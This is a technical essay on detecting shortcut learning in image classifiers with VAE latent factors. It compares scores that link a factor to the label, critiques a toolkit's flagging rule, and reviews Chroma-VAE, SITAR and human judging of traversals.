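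A sparse autoencoder can separate correlated features if these settings are right, but in a real network nobody knows the true number of features. For the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the similarity between atoms as an indirect sign of mixing. This similarity rose sharply when the number of active atoms fell below about 200, and classifiers that used only a few atoms performed best near that number. Many publicly available sparse autoencoders have fewer than 100 active atoms, so an auditor who uses a ready-made one may be working with atoms that mix features.

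### What a mixed factor looks like in an audit

In the dataset with equal numbers of each bird and 95% alignment, the decoder can also use a factor that represents the background to predict the bird, usually correctly. Only $1-0.9^2=19\%$ of the squared error due to bird type remains for a second factor to remove.

How closely bird type follows background can decide whether the bird gets its own factor. With a decoder variance of 1, a factor lowers the total loss only if it can remove a squared error greater than $\beta$, and Müller and colleagues chose $\beta=1.75$ for Waterbirds. Suppose bird type accounts for a squared error of 3, which is enough for a separate factor if birds and backgrounds are unrelated. At 95% alignment, only 0.57 remains after the background factor is accounted for, which is too little. The background factor then carries both properties, and its traversal shows a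 land bird in a forest turning into a water bird on a lake. Real birds also differ in size, colour and pose, so the actual threshold will differ.

An auditor cannot detect the mixture from the score. The table gives the label correlation of four factors the autoencoder might learn, with each property coded as +1 for water and −1 for land.

| What the factor represents | Label correlation | What changes in the traversal |
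|---|---|---|
| Bird type only | 1.00 | The bird |
| Bird type and background equally | 0.97 | Both, together |
| Background only | 0.90 | The background |
| Mismatch between bird and background | 0.22 | Both, in opposite directions |

The mixed factor scores higher than the pure background factor, so an auditor would look at it. But its high score could come from the core feature, the spurious attribute or both.

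A test of reliance also becomes ambiguous, because changing the mixed factor changes the bird and the background together. The output will change whether the classifier uses only the bird or only the background. The auditor would need another way to change one without the other, such as pasting the same bird onto a new background.

### Whether a person can read a mixed factor

Müller and colleagues accept that shortcuts make it hard to separate the factors fully, but they argue that their method still works when one factor contains two or more concepts, because a person can recognise each concept in the traversal. In their COVID-19 example, the factor that moves the chest also changes the appearance of the lungs, and a viewer can judge the two changes separately.

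This is a good answer if the audit only needs to establish association, because a traversal in which the background and the label both change lets the auditor see that they go together. But Müller and colleagues' evidence for it is limited. They already knew the spurious attribute in most of their datasets, including the X-rays, and an attribute is easier to spot in a mixed traversal when one knows what to look for.

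The reply fails when a person cannot tell the mixed properties apart by eye. For example, a difference in contrast between two hospitals' X-ray machines could make lungs look hazier, much as infection does. If one factor encodes both contrast and infection, a viewer may take all the added haze in the traversal for disease. Similarly, if one factor combines age and gender in images of faces, an auditor who sees softer skin and a rounder jaw may not know which is changing.

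When alignment is perfect, a person can still recognise a lake behind a bird, but cannot use the dataset to find out how much a mixed factor depends on each. At 95% alignment, an auditor can check the exceptions, such as the 56 water birds on land in the Waterbirds training set. If their factor values resemble those of land birds on land, the factor mainly follows the background. If they resemble those of water birds on water, it mainly follows the bird. Perfect alignment leaves no exceptions to check, and a second factor would have no remaining error to remove.

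The COVID-19 collection comes close to this case. Chest position, letter markers and contrast can all end up in the same factor as the signs of disease. An auditor who recognises the chest position may stop looking and miss the others.

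## Scores that link a latent factor to the label

An auditor uses scores to decide which traversals to view. The scores all use the label $y_i$ of each image $i$ and its posterior mean $\mu_{ij}$ for each factor $j$, but they can rank the factors differently.

### Label correlation

Pal and colleagues score a factor by the absolute Pearson correlation between its values and the labels:

$$v_j=\frac{|\operatorname{Cov}(\mu_j,y)|}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\mu_j)}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(y)}}.$$

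The score lies between 0 and 1. In a β-VAE trained without labels on red and green MNIST digits, the highest-scoring factor reached about 0.72. Varying this factor changed the digit's colour and largely preserved its shape. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of these images, so a factor with one value for red and another for green would have scored about 0.80. The lower score suggests that the factor's value also varied among digits of the same colour.

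With two classes, the score depends only on the class means $m_0$ and $m_1$, the factor's overall standard deviation $s$, and the share $p$ of images in class 1:

$$v_j=\frac{|m_1-m_0|}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

The last part makes the score small when one class is rare. Suppose a factor has the same spread in both classes, and the class means are two within-class standard deviations apart. The score is 0.71 if the classes are equally common. In the COVID-19 collection, where 408 of 112,528 X-rays are positive, the same separation gives 0.12. Pal and colleagues weight the images to correct for such imbalance. Without that correction, factors with equal spread in both classes still rank in the same order within a dataset, but a fixed cut-off such as 0.3 would reject all but those with the most widely separated class means.

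### Maximum pairwise Wasserstein distance

Müller and colleagues compare the factor's whole distribution in one class with its distribution in another. They use the Wasserstein distance, which in one dimension is the area between the two cumulative distributions. The maximum pairwise Wasserstein distance (MPWD) is the largest such area over all pairs of classes:

$$\operatorname{MPWD}_j=\max_{c,\,c'}\int\big|F_{jc}(t)-F_{jc'}(t)\big|\,dt,$$

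where $F_{jc}(t)$ is the share of images in class $c$ whose value for factor $j$ is at most $t$. The area equals the average distance one would have to move the values of one class to turn them into those of the other, using the shortest possible moves. If both classes have the same number of images, one can sort each list of values, pair them by rank and average the differences. For the values −1, 0, 1 in one class and 0.5, 1, 3 in the other, the differences are 1.5, 1 and 2, so the distance is 1.5.

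If the two distributions have the same shape, the distance equals the difference between their means. If the shapes differ, it can be larger than that difference but not smaller. So when the two classes are equally common, the MPWD divided by the factor's overall standard deviation is at least twice the label correlation, and any excess comes from a difference in shape.

A few extreme images can also raise the distance considerably. If 2% of the images in one class move 10 units further out, the distance can rise by 0.2.

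With more than two classes, the MPWD depends only on the pair of classes with the largest distance. Lemon Quality has three classes: good lemons, bad lemons and photographs with no lemon. A factor for the presence of a lemon could have a high MPWD because of the photographs with no lemon, even if it had the same distribution for good and bad lemons. An auditor should therefore record which pair produced the maximum.

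### Predictiveness

Müller and colleagues' other score comes from a new classifier. They freeze the trained encoder, attach one linear layer and train only that layer to predict the label. The layer computes

$$P(y=c\mid z)=\frac{\exp\big(b_c+\sum_j\theta_{jc}z_j\big)}{\sum_r\exp\big(b_r+\sum_j\theta_{jr}z_j\big)},$$

where $\theta_{jc}$ is the weight of factor $j$ for class $c$ and $b_c$ is a constant for each class. This function, called softmax, turns the class totals into probabilities that sum to 1. The predictiveness of a factor is the sum of its absolute weights:

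$$\operatorname{pred}(z_j)=\sum_c|\theta_{jc}|.$$

With two classes, raising the factor by 1 changes the log odds of class 1 by $\theta_{j1}-\theta_{j2}$. If the weights are 1 and −1, this increase multiplies the odds by $e^2$, about 7.4.

Training fits all the weights together, so each weight reflects what its factor adds to the others, whereas the correlation and the MPWD are computed for one factor at a time. But predictiveness describes the new linear layer, which may use different factors than the classifier under audit does.

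In Müller and colleagues' experiments, the two scores gave similar results. The factor with the spurious attribute had the same rank on both scores in three of the six datasets, and its ranks differed by one place in the other three.

### Mutual information

Mutual information is the most general of the four measures. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label when one learns the factor's value:

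$$I(z_j;y)=\sum_c\int p(z_j,c)\,\ln\frac{p(z_j,c)}{p(z_j)\,p(c)}\,dz_j.$$

The mutual information between a factor and the label is zero only if the two are independent, so it detects any kind of link between them. It does not depend on the factor's units or on how the classes are numbered. For two equally common classes, its maximum is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

The difficulty is that the formula requires the true distributions, and an auditor has only a sample. ApXML's *disentanglement metrics*, a course page, describes a common estimate: divide the factor's range into bins, count the images of each class in each bin, and use the proportions as probabilities. Wide bins can hide differences between the classes. Narrow bins contain few images, and their chance differences look like information. For $B$ bins, $C$ classes and $N$ images, an unrelated factor gets an average estimate of roughly

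$$\frac{(B-1)(C-1)}{2N}\text{ nats}.$$

With 20 bins and two classes, the estimated mutual information between an unrelated factor and the label averages about 0.074 nats for 128 images, but only 0.002 for the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds. With 128 images, the unrelated factor therefore looks about as informative as if it and the label were two normal variables with a correlation of 0.37.

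Estimating the information in several factors together is much harder. Three factors with ten bins each make 1,000 cells, and six make a million, far more than the number of images in any of these datasets.

### Where the scores disagree

**(a) The classes differ only in spread.** Suppose a factor is normally distributed with mean 0 in both classes, but its standard deviation is 0.5 in one and 1.3 in the other. This could happen if one class's images came from a single hospital that used a fixed exposure, and the other's came from many websites whose exposures varied around the same average.

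The class means are equal, so the label correlation is zero. A linear classifier would also give the factor a weight of zero, because raising the factor does not consistently favour either class. The Wasserstein distance is the difference in standard deviations times the average absolute value of a standard normal variable:

$$(1.3-0.5)\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.64.$$

The mutual information is about 0.15 nats. A non-linear classifier could use this factor by assigning values within 0.75 of the mean to the first class and all others to the second. It would be right 72% of the time if the classes were equally common.

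**(b) A factor matters only in combination.** Let the label be $y=\pm1$, and let $n$ be normally distributed noise that is independent of the label. Suppose the first factor is $z_1=y+n$ and the second is $z_2=n$. The second factor has the same distribution in both classes, so its correlation, MPWD and mutual information with the label are all zero. But

$$z_1-z_2=y,$$

so subtracting it gives the label exactly. This rule gives both factors equally large weights, and they would have the same predictiveness.

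For example, $z_1$ might be the brightness of a corner where one class has a white tag, and $z_2$ the exposure of the whole image. Exposure changes the corner's brightness in both classes, so subtracting it reveals the tag. An auditor who ranked factors by how much they help predict the label might report exposure as a spurious attribute, although it is unrelated to the label. A classifier that uses both factors would still respond to a change in exposure alone, so a test of which factors that classifier relies on could correctly identify exposure.

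Perfect separation also makes the size of the weights arbitrary. Scaling up the weights always reduces the training loss, so without a penalty they keep growing, and predictiveness depends on when training stops.

**(c) Two factors are copies.** Suppose a factor would have a predictiveness of 2 on its own, but the code contains it twice. Any two weights with the right sum give the same predictions, so each copy might score only 1, and a weaker factor that scores 1.5 would rank above both. The other three measures give each copy its full score.

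A penalty on large weights can determine how the copies share the weight. *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models for breast cancer risk* explains that a ridge penalty, which adds up the squared weights, has a unique solution. Identical copies then split the weight equally. A lasso penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and sets some weights to exactly zero, so it may give one copy no weight. Without a penalty, identical copies receive identical updates, and any difference between their random starting weights remains.

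Exact copies are unlikely in practice, but partial ones may be common, given the correlated posterior means that Locatello and colleagues found.

The table gives the scores for all three cases, assuming the classes are equally common and the noise variance is 1. Its last column gives the total absolute weight in a linear classifier. In (b), $w$ is any positive number.

| Factor | Label correlation | MPWD | Mutual information (nats) | Predictiveness |
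|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Different spreads | 0 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0 |
| (b) $z_1=y+n$ | 0.71 | 2 | 0.34 | $w$ |
| (b) $z_2=n$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | $w$ |
| (c) $y+n$, only copy | 0.71 | 2 | 0.34 | 2 |
| (c) $y+n$, each of two copies | 0.71 | 2 | 0.34 | 1 |

All four measures miss some links. Suppose the label is 1 when two independent factors have the same sign and 0 when their signs differ. If each factor is positive half the time, neither alone contains any information about the label. A linear classifier gains nothing from using them together, but a neural network could still learn the rule.

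A rare attribute can also score low even when its presence always identifies the class. If a tag occurs in 10% of one class's images and in none of the other's, a factor that records the tag perfectly has a label correlation of only 0.23 and a mutual information of 0.04 nats. Predictiveness may rank this factor higher, because training without a penalty keeps increasing the factor's weight.

### Scale

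A factor's units affect predictiveness and MPWD in opposite ways. Halving all of a factor's values halves its distances but doubles the weights the linear classifier needs to make the same predictions. The next table compares a factor with a halved version of itself. In each row, the factor is the only input to the linear classifier, and the two classes are equally common and have the same spread.

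| Difference between class means | Standard deviation within each class | MPWD | Predictiveness | Label correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 0.71 |

Both versions separate the classes equally well, but MPWD ranks the first higher and predictiveness ranks the second higher. Müller and colleagues' tuning rule reduces this problem by keeping each factor's variance close to 1. An auditor can remove the problem by dividing every factor by its standard deviation before computing either score.

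Scale also matters for the mixed bird and background factors of the previous section. Suppose one factor is half the sum of bird type and background, and the other is half their difference, with each property coded as +1 or −1. Adding the factors gives bird type exactly, so both have the same predictiveness even though their label correlations are 0.97 and 0.22. If each factor is first divided by its standard deviation, the weights have the same ratio as the correlations, 0.97 to 0.22.

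In their comparison with heatmaps, Müller and colleagues score each feature of an ordinary image classifier by the average product of its value and its weight. This measure avoids the problem above because it stays the same when the feature is rescaled.

### Weights that differ without changing the predictions

Softmax makes predictiveness ambiguous in a second way. Suppose a factor has weights of 1 and −1 for two classes. Adding 2 to both gives 3 and 1. Each class total then rises by $2z_j$, which multiplies both the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula by $e^{2z_j}$, and this cancels. The predictions stay the same for every image, but predictiveness rises from 2 to 4.

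One remedy is to express the weights relative to one class. *A powerful penalized multinomial logistic regression approach* gives an alternative form of the model that does this by subtracting the last class's weights from all the others. The weights in both versions of the example then become 2 and 0, and the score is 2.

With three or more classes, however, the score depends on which class is the reference. If a factor's weights are 2, 0 and 0, their absolute differences from the reference class's weight add up to 2 when the last class is the reference and 4 when the first is. Subtracting the factor's average weight over all classes removes the need for a reference class. The weights become 1.33, −0.67 and −0.67, and their absolute values add up to 2.67. Adding the same constant to all the original weights would not change this total.

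The problem is usually small when there are only two classes. If the weights are $a+d$ and $a-d$, their absolute values add up to

$$|a+d|+|a-d|=2\max(|a|,|d|),$$

so the shared constant $a$ affects the score only if it is larger than $d$. Training changes the two weights by equal and opposite amounts, which leaves $a$ at its random starting value unless there is a penalty. With starting weights of 0.15 and 0.11, the factor's score could never fall below 0.26, even if the factor were useless. A strong factor would be unaffected.

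### Class numbers

The label correlation formula treats $y$ as a number. This works for two classes, because swapping their numbers only reverses the sign of the correlation. With three or more unordered classes, the result depends on how the classes are numbered, which is arbitrary.

Suppose three equally common classes are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and a factor is 1 for one class and 0 for the others. The label correlation is zero if that class is number 1 and 0.87 if it is number 2, even though the factor identifies that class perfectly in both cases.

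A per-class version replaces the class number with an indicator that is 1 for images of class $c$ and 0 for all others:

$$v_{jc}=\big|\operatorname{Corr}\big(\mu_j,\mathbf 1[y=c]\big)\big|.$$

The auditor computes this for every class and takes the largest value. The factor in the example then scores 1 however the classes are numbered. This version suits datasets such as BAR, a set of photographs of six actions in which each action tends to occur in front of its own type of background. Pal and colleagues tested their method on BAR.

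The per-class version can still give too low a score to a factor that arranges several classes in a line. For the five-colour version of MNIST, Müller and colleagues show a factor whose traversal runs from red to blue. If five equally common groups were equally spaced along such a factor, the groups at the ends would each score 0.71 and the middle group zero, although the factor would identify every group exactly. The correlation ratio, which is the square root of the share of a factor's variance that lies between the class means, would be 1 here. With two classes, it equals the ordinary label correlation.

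### Sampling error

A factor unrelated to the label still has some correlation with it in a finite sample. For $N$ independent images, this chance correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt N$.

| Sample | Images | Typical chance correlation, $1/\sqrt N$ | About 95% of chance values lie within |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training batch | 128 | 0.088 | ±0.17 |
| Waterbirds training set | 4,795 | 0.014 | ±0.03 |
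| CelebA training set | 162,770 | 0.0025 | ±0.005 |

The first row matters because Pal and colleagues recompute the score for every batch during training, and they use batches of 128 with pretrained features. With 512 factors, about 26 that are unrelated to the label would score above 0.17 in each batch, and the highest score among them would usually be close to 0.3. Choosing among many factors causes other problems, which become severe with thousands of factors.

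These errors do little harm in the method of Pal and colleagues, who add noise to each factor in proportion to its score. They show that, for small amounts of noise, this penalises the classifier's sensitivity to the factor in proportion to the square of the score. The squared score averages about $1/128=0.008$ for an unrelated factor and is 0.52 for a factor that scores 0.72, so the penalty on the stronger factor is about 65 times as large.

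Ranking weak factors requires more precision. Averaging absolute correlations over many batches doesn't provide it, because positive and negative chance correlations can't cancel once their signs are removed. In batches of 128, an unrelated factor has an average absolute correlation of 0.07, no matter how many batches are averaged. Averaging the signed correlations before taking the absolute value works better, as does computing the score once on the whole dataset.

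Rare classes make batches even less suitable for computing the correlation. A random batch of 128 images from the COVID-19 collection has a 63% chance of containing no positive X-ray, which would leave the correlation undefined.

MPWD has a similar bias, since two samples from the same distribution never match exactly. For a normally distributed factor with standard deviation 1, the average chance distance between classes with $n_1$ and $n_2$ images is approximately

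$$1.29\sqrt{\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}}.$$

This gives 0.23 for two classes of 64 images and 0.06 for the full COVID-19 collection. In the second case, the 408 positive images account for nearly all the error, so adding negative images would barely reduce it. With several classes, taking the largest distance over all pairs raises the chance value further.

A permutation test gives the chance level of any of these scores. The auditor shuffles the labels among the images, recomputes the score and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If only three of the shuffled scores reach the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. For predictiveness, the auditor retrains the linear layer after each shuffle but keeps the encoder fixed. Both the test and the $1/\sqrt N$ rule assume independent images. If a dataset contains several X-rays of each patient, the auditor should shuffle labels between patients instead,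 and $N$ is closer to the number of patients.

### The flagging rule in ShortKit-ML

ShortKit-ML is an open-source Python toolkit with several shortcut detectors, including one based on Müller and colleagues' method. By default, this detector trains a VAE with 10 factors and $\beta=3$, the values Müller and colleagues chose for Lemon Quality. It then trains the linear classifier and computes predictiveness and MPWD for each factor.

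According to ShortKit-ML's guide *VAE (Variational Autoencoder) Shortcut Detection*, the detector flags a factor if its normalised predictiveness exceeds 0.5. It reports high risk if it flags at least half of the factors, moderate risk if it flags fewer than half but at least one, and low risk if it flags none.

The code in ShortKit-ML's *VAE API* shows how the normalisation works. It divides every score by the highest one:

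$$\tilde p_j=\frac{\operatorname{pred}(z_j)}{\max_k\operatorname{pred}(z_k)}.$$

The highest-scoring factor therefore always gets exactly 1, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5. Under the documented rule, the detector must flag at least one factor in every dataset unless all the weights are exactly zero, which is practically impossible when training starts from random weights. The result could be "low" only if the user raised the threshold to 1 or more, and then no factor could exceed it.

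The guide's usage example generates 200 images of random noise and gives them random labels. Under the documented rule, the detector would report a shortcut even though there is none.

The detector can report a higher risk for a dataset with no association than for one with a strongly predictive factor. If one factor has a predictiveness of 4 and the other nine have 0.5, the normalised scores are 1 and 0.125, so the detector flags one factor and reports a moderate risk. In a dataset with no association, all the weights would be small but might be similar in size. If five of the factors scored between 0.06 and 0.10 and the rest less than 0.05, the detector would flag five and report a high risk. If chance weights are independent and normally distributed, the rule flags about four of ten factors on average, and five or more roughly 30% of the time.

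The default threshold is half of the highest score, which may select one factor or all ten, although the code's documentation describes it as the "top half". Apart from MPWD, the detector reports only normalised scores, so its output doesn't show whether the largest predictiveness was 4 or 0.04. A user can compare the unnormalised MPWD with its chance level, which is about 0.18 for 100 images per class if the factor has a standard deviation of 1.

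The normalised scores can still rank the factors for viewing, which is how Müller and colleagues use predictiveness. To decide whether there is any association to investigate, a user would have to compare the original scores with those from shuffled labels. Even a factor that passes that test may be a core feature.

### Comparison of the scores

| Score | Detects | Misses | Assumes or depends on |
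|---|---|---|---|
| Label correlation | Differences between class means | Differences in spread or shape; factors that matter only in combination | Two classes or a numerical label; the share of images in each class |
| MPWD | Any difference between a factor's distributions in two classes | Factors that matter only in combination; which pair of classes differs, unless recorded | Comparable scales; enough images in every class; no undue influence from extreme values |
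| Predictiveness | Factors that help a linear classifier, including in combination with others | Non-linear links; the full importance of a factor with copies | Comparable scales; a fixed softmax convention; the penalty and length of training |
| Mutual information | Any link between one factor and the label | Factors that matter only in combination, unless estimated jointly | Enough images for the chosen bins; a correction for upward bias in small samples |

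## Deciding whether a predictive factor is spurious

A latent factor with a high score is associated with the label, but so are core features. If the labels are accurate, no other property can predict them better than the core feature does. An auditor therefore can't determine from association scores which of the top-ranked factors the task should depend on.

### One dataset with two possible core features

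*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with coloured digits in two classes. In the training data, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time.

| Shape | Colour | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the label | Agrees | 63.75% |
| Agrees | Disagrees | 11.25% |
| Disagrees | Agrees | 21.25% |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | 3.75% |

The Colored MNIST data could have been generated in two ways. In the actual dataset, the label follows the digit's shape, with 25% errors, and the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. The label could instead follow the colour, with 15% errors, while the shape matches the label 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. Colour is spurious in the first case and core in the second, yet the combined images and labels have the same distribution. The scores are therefore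 the same too, including the label correlation, which is 0.7 for colour and 0.5 for shape.

Lin and colleagues prove that whenever a dataset contains a spurious feature linked to the label, a different process with a different set of core features could have produced the same data. A method that receives only images and labels must therefore treat both cases alike, and it will be wrong in one of them unless it ignores both features.

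They also built the second dataset, MCOLOR, and compared several methods on it and on Colored MNIST. One was Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), from the 2020 paper of that name by Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel. EIIL starts with an ordinary trained classifier and divides the data into two groups in which that classifier's predictions relate to the label as differently as possible. It then trains a new classifier to use features whose relation to the label is the same in both groups. Another method, invariant risk minimization, also trains a classifier to use such features, but someone has to supply the groups. The table gives each method's accuracy on test data in which the spurious feature usually does not match the label.

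| Method | Colored MNIST (shape is core) | MCOLOR (colour is core) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization with known groups | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Creager and colleagues explain that EIIL works best when the first classifier relies only on the spurious feature. This is nearly the case on Colored MNIST. On MCOLOR, the first classifier also relies mostly on colour, but colour is the core feature there, so EIIL steers the final model away from it.

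Invariant risk minimization did well on both datasets because it used information about which half each image came from. In Colored MNIST, the link between colour and label differs between the halves, while the link between shape and label stays the same. Records of where or when each image was taken could provide similar information. But they would not help with the COVID-19 collection. Each source supplied only positive or only negative images, so an auditor can't compare how a property relates to the diagnosis in different sources.

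### What the judge looks at

Müller and colleagues leave the decision to a human judge. For each high-scoring factor, the judge first sees a traversal from the factor's lowest value in the dataset to its highest.

For Lemon Quality, they start with one photograph from each of the three classes and vary factor 2 from −3.75 to 3.64. The decoded images change from close-up to distant views, or the reverse, so the factor appears to represent zoom. Their formula adds each value to the photograph's own value, which could take the factor well beyond its range in the dataset. Setting the factor directly to each value avoids this.

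The ends of a traversal exaggerate the variation in the dataset. If factor 2 is roughly normal with a variance of 1, as the tuning rule is meant to ensure, about 95% of the 2,533 photographs lie between −2 and 2, and only about seven lie beyond ±3. An auditor can see typical variation in the middle of the row.

The judge then looks at real photographs with extreme values of the factor. Those at one end are mostly close-ups of bad lemons, and those at the other are mostly distant shots of good ones. This confirms that the factor corresponds to zoom in real images as well as in decoded ones. The camera's distance from a lemon does not affect the lemon's quality, so the judge concludes that zoom is spurious. Brown patches are also associated with bad lemons, but they are a core feature because they are part of what makes a lemon bad.

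The extreme photographs would be poor evidence without the traversal. When a factor is associated with the label, most images at each end come from one class, so they share that class's other properties. Suppose two equally common classes have means one standard deviation apart on a factor, which gives a label correlation of 0.45. About 95% of images three standard deviations above the midpoint then belong to the same class. The close-ups of bad lemons would therefore show many brown patches even if the factor represented only zoom. An auditor can reduce this problem by comparing extreme images within a single class, such as the bad lemons with the lowest and highest values.

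### Why the decision needs outside knowledge

Müller and colleagues argue that a human has to judge whether a factor is spurious. A trained model captures only the statistics of its dataset, while a person also knows what the task means and how the world works.

The proof by Lin and colleagues supports much of this argument, since it shows that images and labels alone are not enough to tell whether a factor is spurious. But the missing information need not come from a person looking at pictures. Records of each image's source were enough for invariant risk minimization on the coloured digits, although someone still had to choose useful records and decide that a stable relation to the label was the right test.

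The results of Müller and colleagues also show that ranking factors by predictiveness cannot replace judging whether a factor is spurious. The factor with the known spurious attribute ranked first only in Colored MNIST. In each of the other five datasets, at least one other factor had a higher predictiveness.

### How reliable the judge is

Müller and colleagues call the judge's task effortless, but they do not report how many people judged their traversals or how often the judges agreed. Mixed factors are one source of error.

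Traversals can also give a false sense of understanding. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* with 90 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some of them used traversals or sets of example images to judge whether one factor of an image was low, medium or high. Each participant worked with three models: one whose factors were the true properties of the images, a VAE, and an ordinary autoencoder that mixed the properties heavily.

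Ross and colleagues found no reliable difference in participants' performance across the three models, and participants were about equally confident with all of them. If traversals and examples helped people understand factors, participants should have done best with the true properties. On one dataset of simple curves, those who used example images did better with the mixed factors (81% correct) than with the true properties (65%). In a small pilot study, people who thought aloud said they matched pictures by eye without working out what the factor meant.

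Other participants had to turn one image into another by moving a slider for each factor. This time the models differed clearly. On the dSprites shapes, participants succeeded 75% of the time with the true properties, 51% with the VAE and 15% with the ordinary autoencoder. Sliders may therefore help a judge notice that a factor mixes several properties. Neither task required participants to name a property, so the study does not show how often a judge would name one wrongly.

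Several judges can check one another. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) had five Mechanical Turk workers judge each feature, although these were features inside an image classifier, not the factors of a generative model. The workers saw images with the feature highlighted, along with photographs of the object to be recognised, and said whether the highlighted part belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. A feature counted as spurious if a majority chose either of the last two answers, which happened for 160 of the 1,160 features.

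*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports a larger round with 3,840 further features. The 137 workers also gave reasons for their answers and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each judgement cost 10 cents. At that rate, five judgements on each of an audit's top three factors would cost $1.50.

The question these workers answered would not suit every latent factor. A worker might call a person's gender part of the main object because it is part of the face, but gender is still spurious when the label is hair colour. The question also suits zoom poorly, since zoom is not part of any object. *Salient ImageNet* acknowledges that its procedure may miss properties such as gender or race, which heatmaps cannot show. For latent factors, an auditor would do better to ask whether the property should affect the label.

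Judgements based on a few images may also fail to hold for a larger set. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) checked whether the property that workers had inferred from five images was also highlighted in about 260 images with high values of the same feature. This was true for 96.5% of the core features but only 86.8% of the spurious ones. An auditor could use a similar check on latent factors to find out whether a name based on a few traversals fits the rest of the dataset.

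Judges may disagree because the task is unclear. One common test on CelebA uses "attractive" as the label and treats smiling as the spurious attribute. The label records annotators' opinions, and some people would say a smile is part of what makes a face attractive. More pictures would not resolve this, so whoever commissions the classifier has to decide what the label should mean.

### Chroma-VAE: separating the feature that is easiest to encode

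Two methods try to do without a judge. They assume that shortcuts differ from core features in some way that a program can measure.

In *Chroma-VAE*, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) assume that a shortcut predicts the label well and takes less information to encode than other predictive features. A coloured patch in the corner of a photograph fits this description better than the shape of a face.

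Their method has two stages:

1. They divide the latent code into two parts, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The decoder uses both parts to rebuild the image, but a classifier receives only $z_1$. They train all the networks together to minimise
$$-\mathcal{L}(x)-\lambda\log p(y\mid\mu_1),$$
where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the VAE objective, $\mu_1$ is the posterior mean of $z_1$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the classification task.
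2. They discard this classifier, freeze the encoder and train a new classifier on the posterior mean of $z_2$.

The label directly influences only $z_1$ in the first stage. If $z_1$ is small, it can hold the shortcut but little else, so the decoder has to get the rest of the image from $z_2$. Yang and colleagues use 8 of 32 factors for $z_1$ on Colored MNIST.

They tested the assumption by adding a 10-by-10-pixel blue patch to 90% of the images of blond people in CelebA. They then trained ordinary classifiers with hidden layers of 4, 32 or 128 units to recognise blond hair. The heatmaps concentrated more on the patch when the hidden layer was smaller. In a separate test, they trained a decoder to rebuild images from a classifier's hidden layer. The decoder reproduced the patch sharply but gave everyone with a patch much the same face.

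The Chroma-VAE paper tested what each part of the code contains by replacing the other part with random noise and decoding the result. Keeping $z_1$ produced many different faces, all with the patch. Keeping $z_2$ produced faces that looked like the original, usually without the patch.

This is good evidence that the method can separate a small, simple shortcut. But a property can be easy to encode and still be core. In MCOLOR, colour is both the core feature and the easiest to encode, so Chroma-VAE would probably put it in $z_1$ and discard it. The method may also discard useful features if a dataset has no shortcut. Spurious attributes can also take a lot of information to encode, and Yang and colleagues give the backgrounds in Waterbirds as an example.

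The method also does not fully remove the need for a person. If $z_1$ is too large, it also captures core features. Yang and colleagues suggest choosing its size by looking at partly randomised images like those above and checking that $z_1$ contains the shortcut, which requires someone who already knows the shortcut. They say that most small sizes work well when the shortcut is unknown.

### A shortcut that is smaller but still present

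Pal and colleagues later argued that Chroma-VAE scales down the shortcut in $z_2$ without removing it. The best classifier that Yang and colleagues trained on $z_2$ for Colored MNIST was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the most common label among the training images with the most similar codes. Pal and colleagues found that most of the method's robustness disappeared when they used logistic regression or a small neural network instead, but they give no figures for this comparison.

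The choice of classifier matters when factors differ in scale. Suppose one factor in $z_2$ is +1 or −1 depending on the digit's shape, and another is +0.05 or −0.05 depending on its colour. A difference in shape adds 4 to the squared distance between two codes, while a difference in colour adds only 0.01. Variation in handwriting would usually add much more than 0.01, so colour has almost no effect on which images are nearest. But a linear classifier can multiply the colour factor by 20, which makes it as large as the shape factor. If colour predicts the label better than shape does, training will favour such a large weight.

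The VAE's objective does little to prevent such traces. With a spread of 1, a posterior mean of ±0.05 adds only $\tfrac12\times0.05^2=0.00125$ nats to the KL term. The decoder receives a random draw, whose noise almost completely obscures this small difference. But the new classifier receives the noise-free posterior means and can recover the colour from them perfectly.

Yang and colleagues checked for colour in $z_2$ by reversing the colour of every training image. They found that the factors in $z_2$ changed less than those in $z_1$. However, $z_2$ would pass this test even if it contained a scaled-down copy of the colour. A stricter test would be to train a linear classifier to predict colour from $z_2$ after dividing each factor by its standard deviation.

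### SITAR: adding noise to factors that correlate with the label

Pal and colleagues call their own method SITAR, short for Shortcut Invariance via Targeted Anisotropic Regularization. They assume that, in a disentangled code, shortcut factors correlate more strongly with the label than core factors do. During training, SITAR adds noise to each factor in proportion to its label correlation $v_j$:

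$$\bar z_j=z_j+\alpha\,v_j\,e_j,\qquad e_j\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the overall amount of noise. With $\alpha=1$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.72 for a factor with a label correlation of 0.72, and 0.1 for a factor with a correlation of 0.1.

The classifier $f$ trains together with the VAE and has two goals. It must predict the label from the noisy code $\bar z$, and its output for $\bar z$ must stay close to its output for the original code $z$. The loss for the second goal is

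$$\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\|f(z)-f(\bar z)\|^2\big].$$

For a linear classifier with one output, $f(z)=\sum_j w_jz_j$, the noise changes the output by $\alpha\sum_j w_jv_je_j$. The noise values are independent, so this loss equals

$$\lambda\alpha^2\sum_j v_j^2w_j^2.$$

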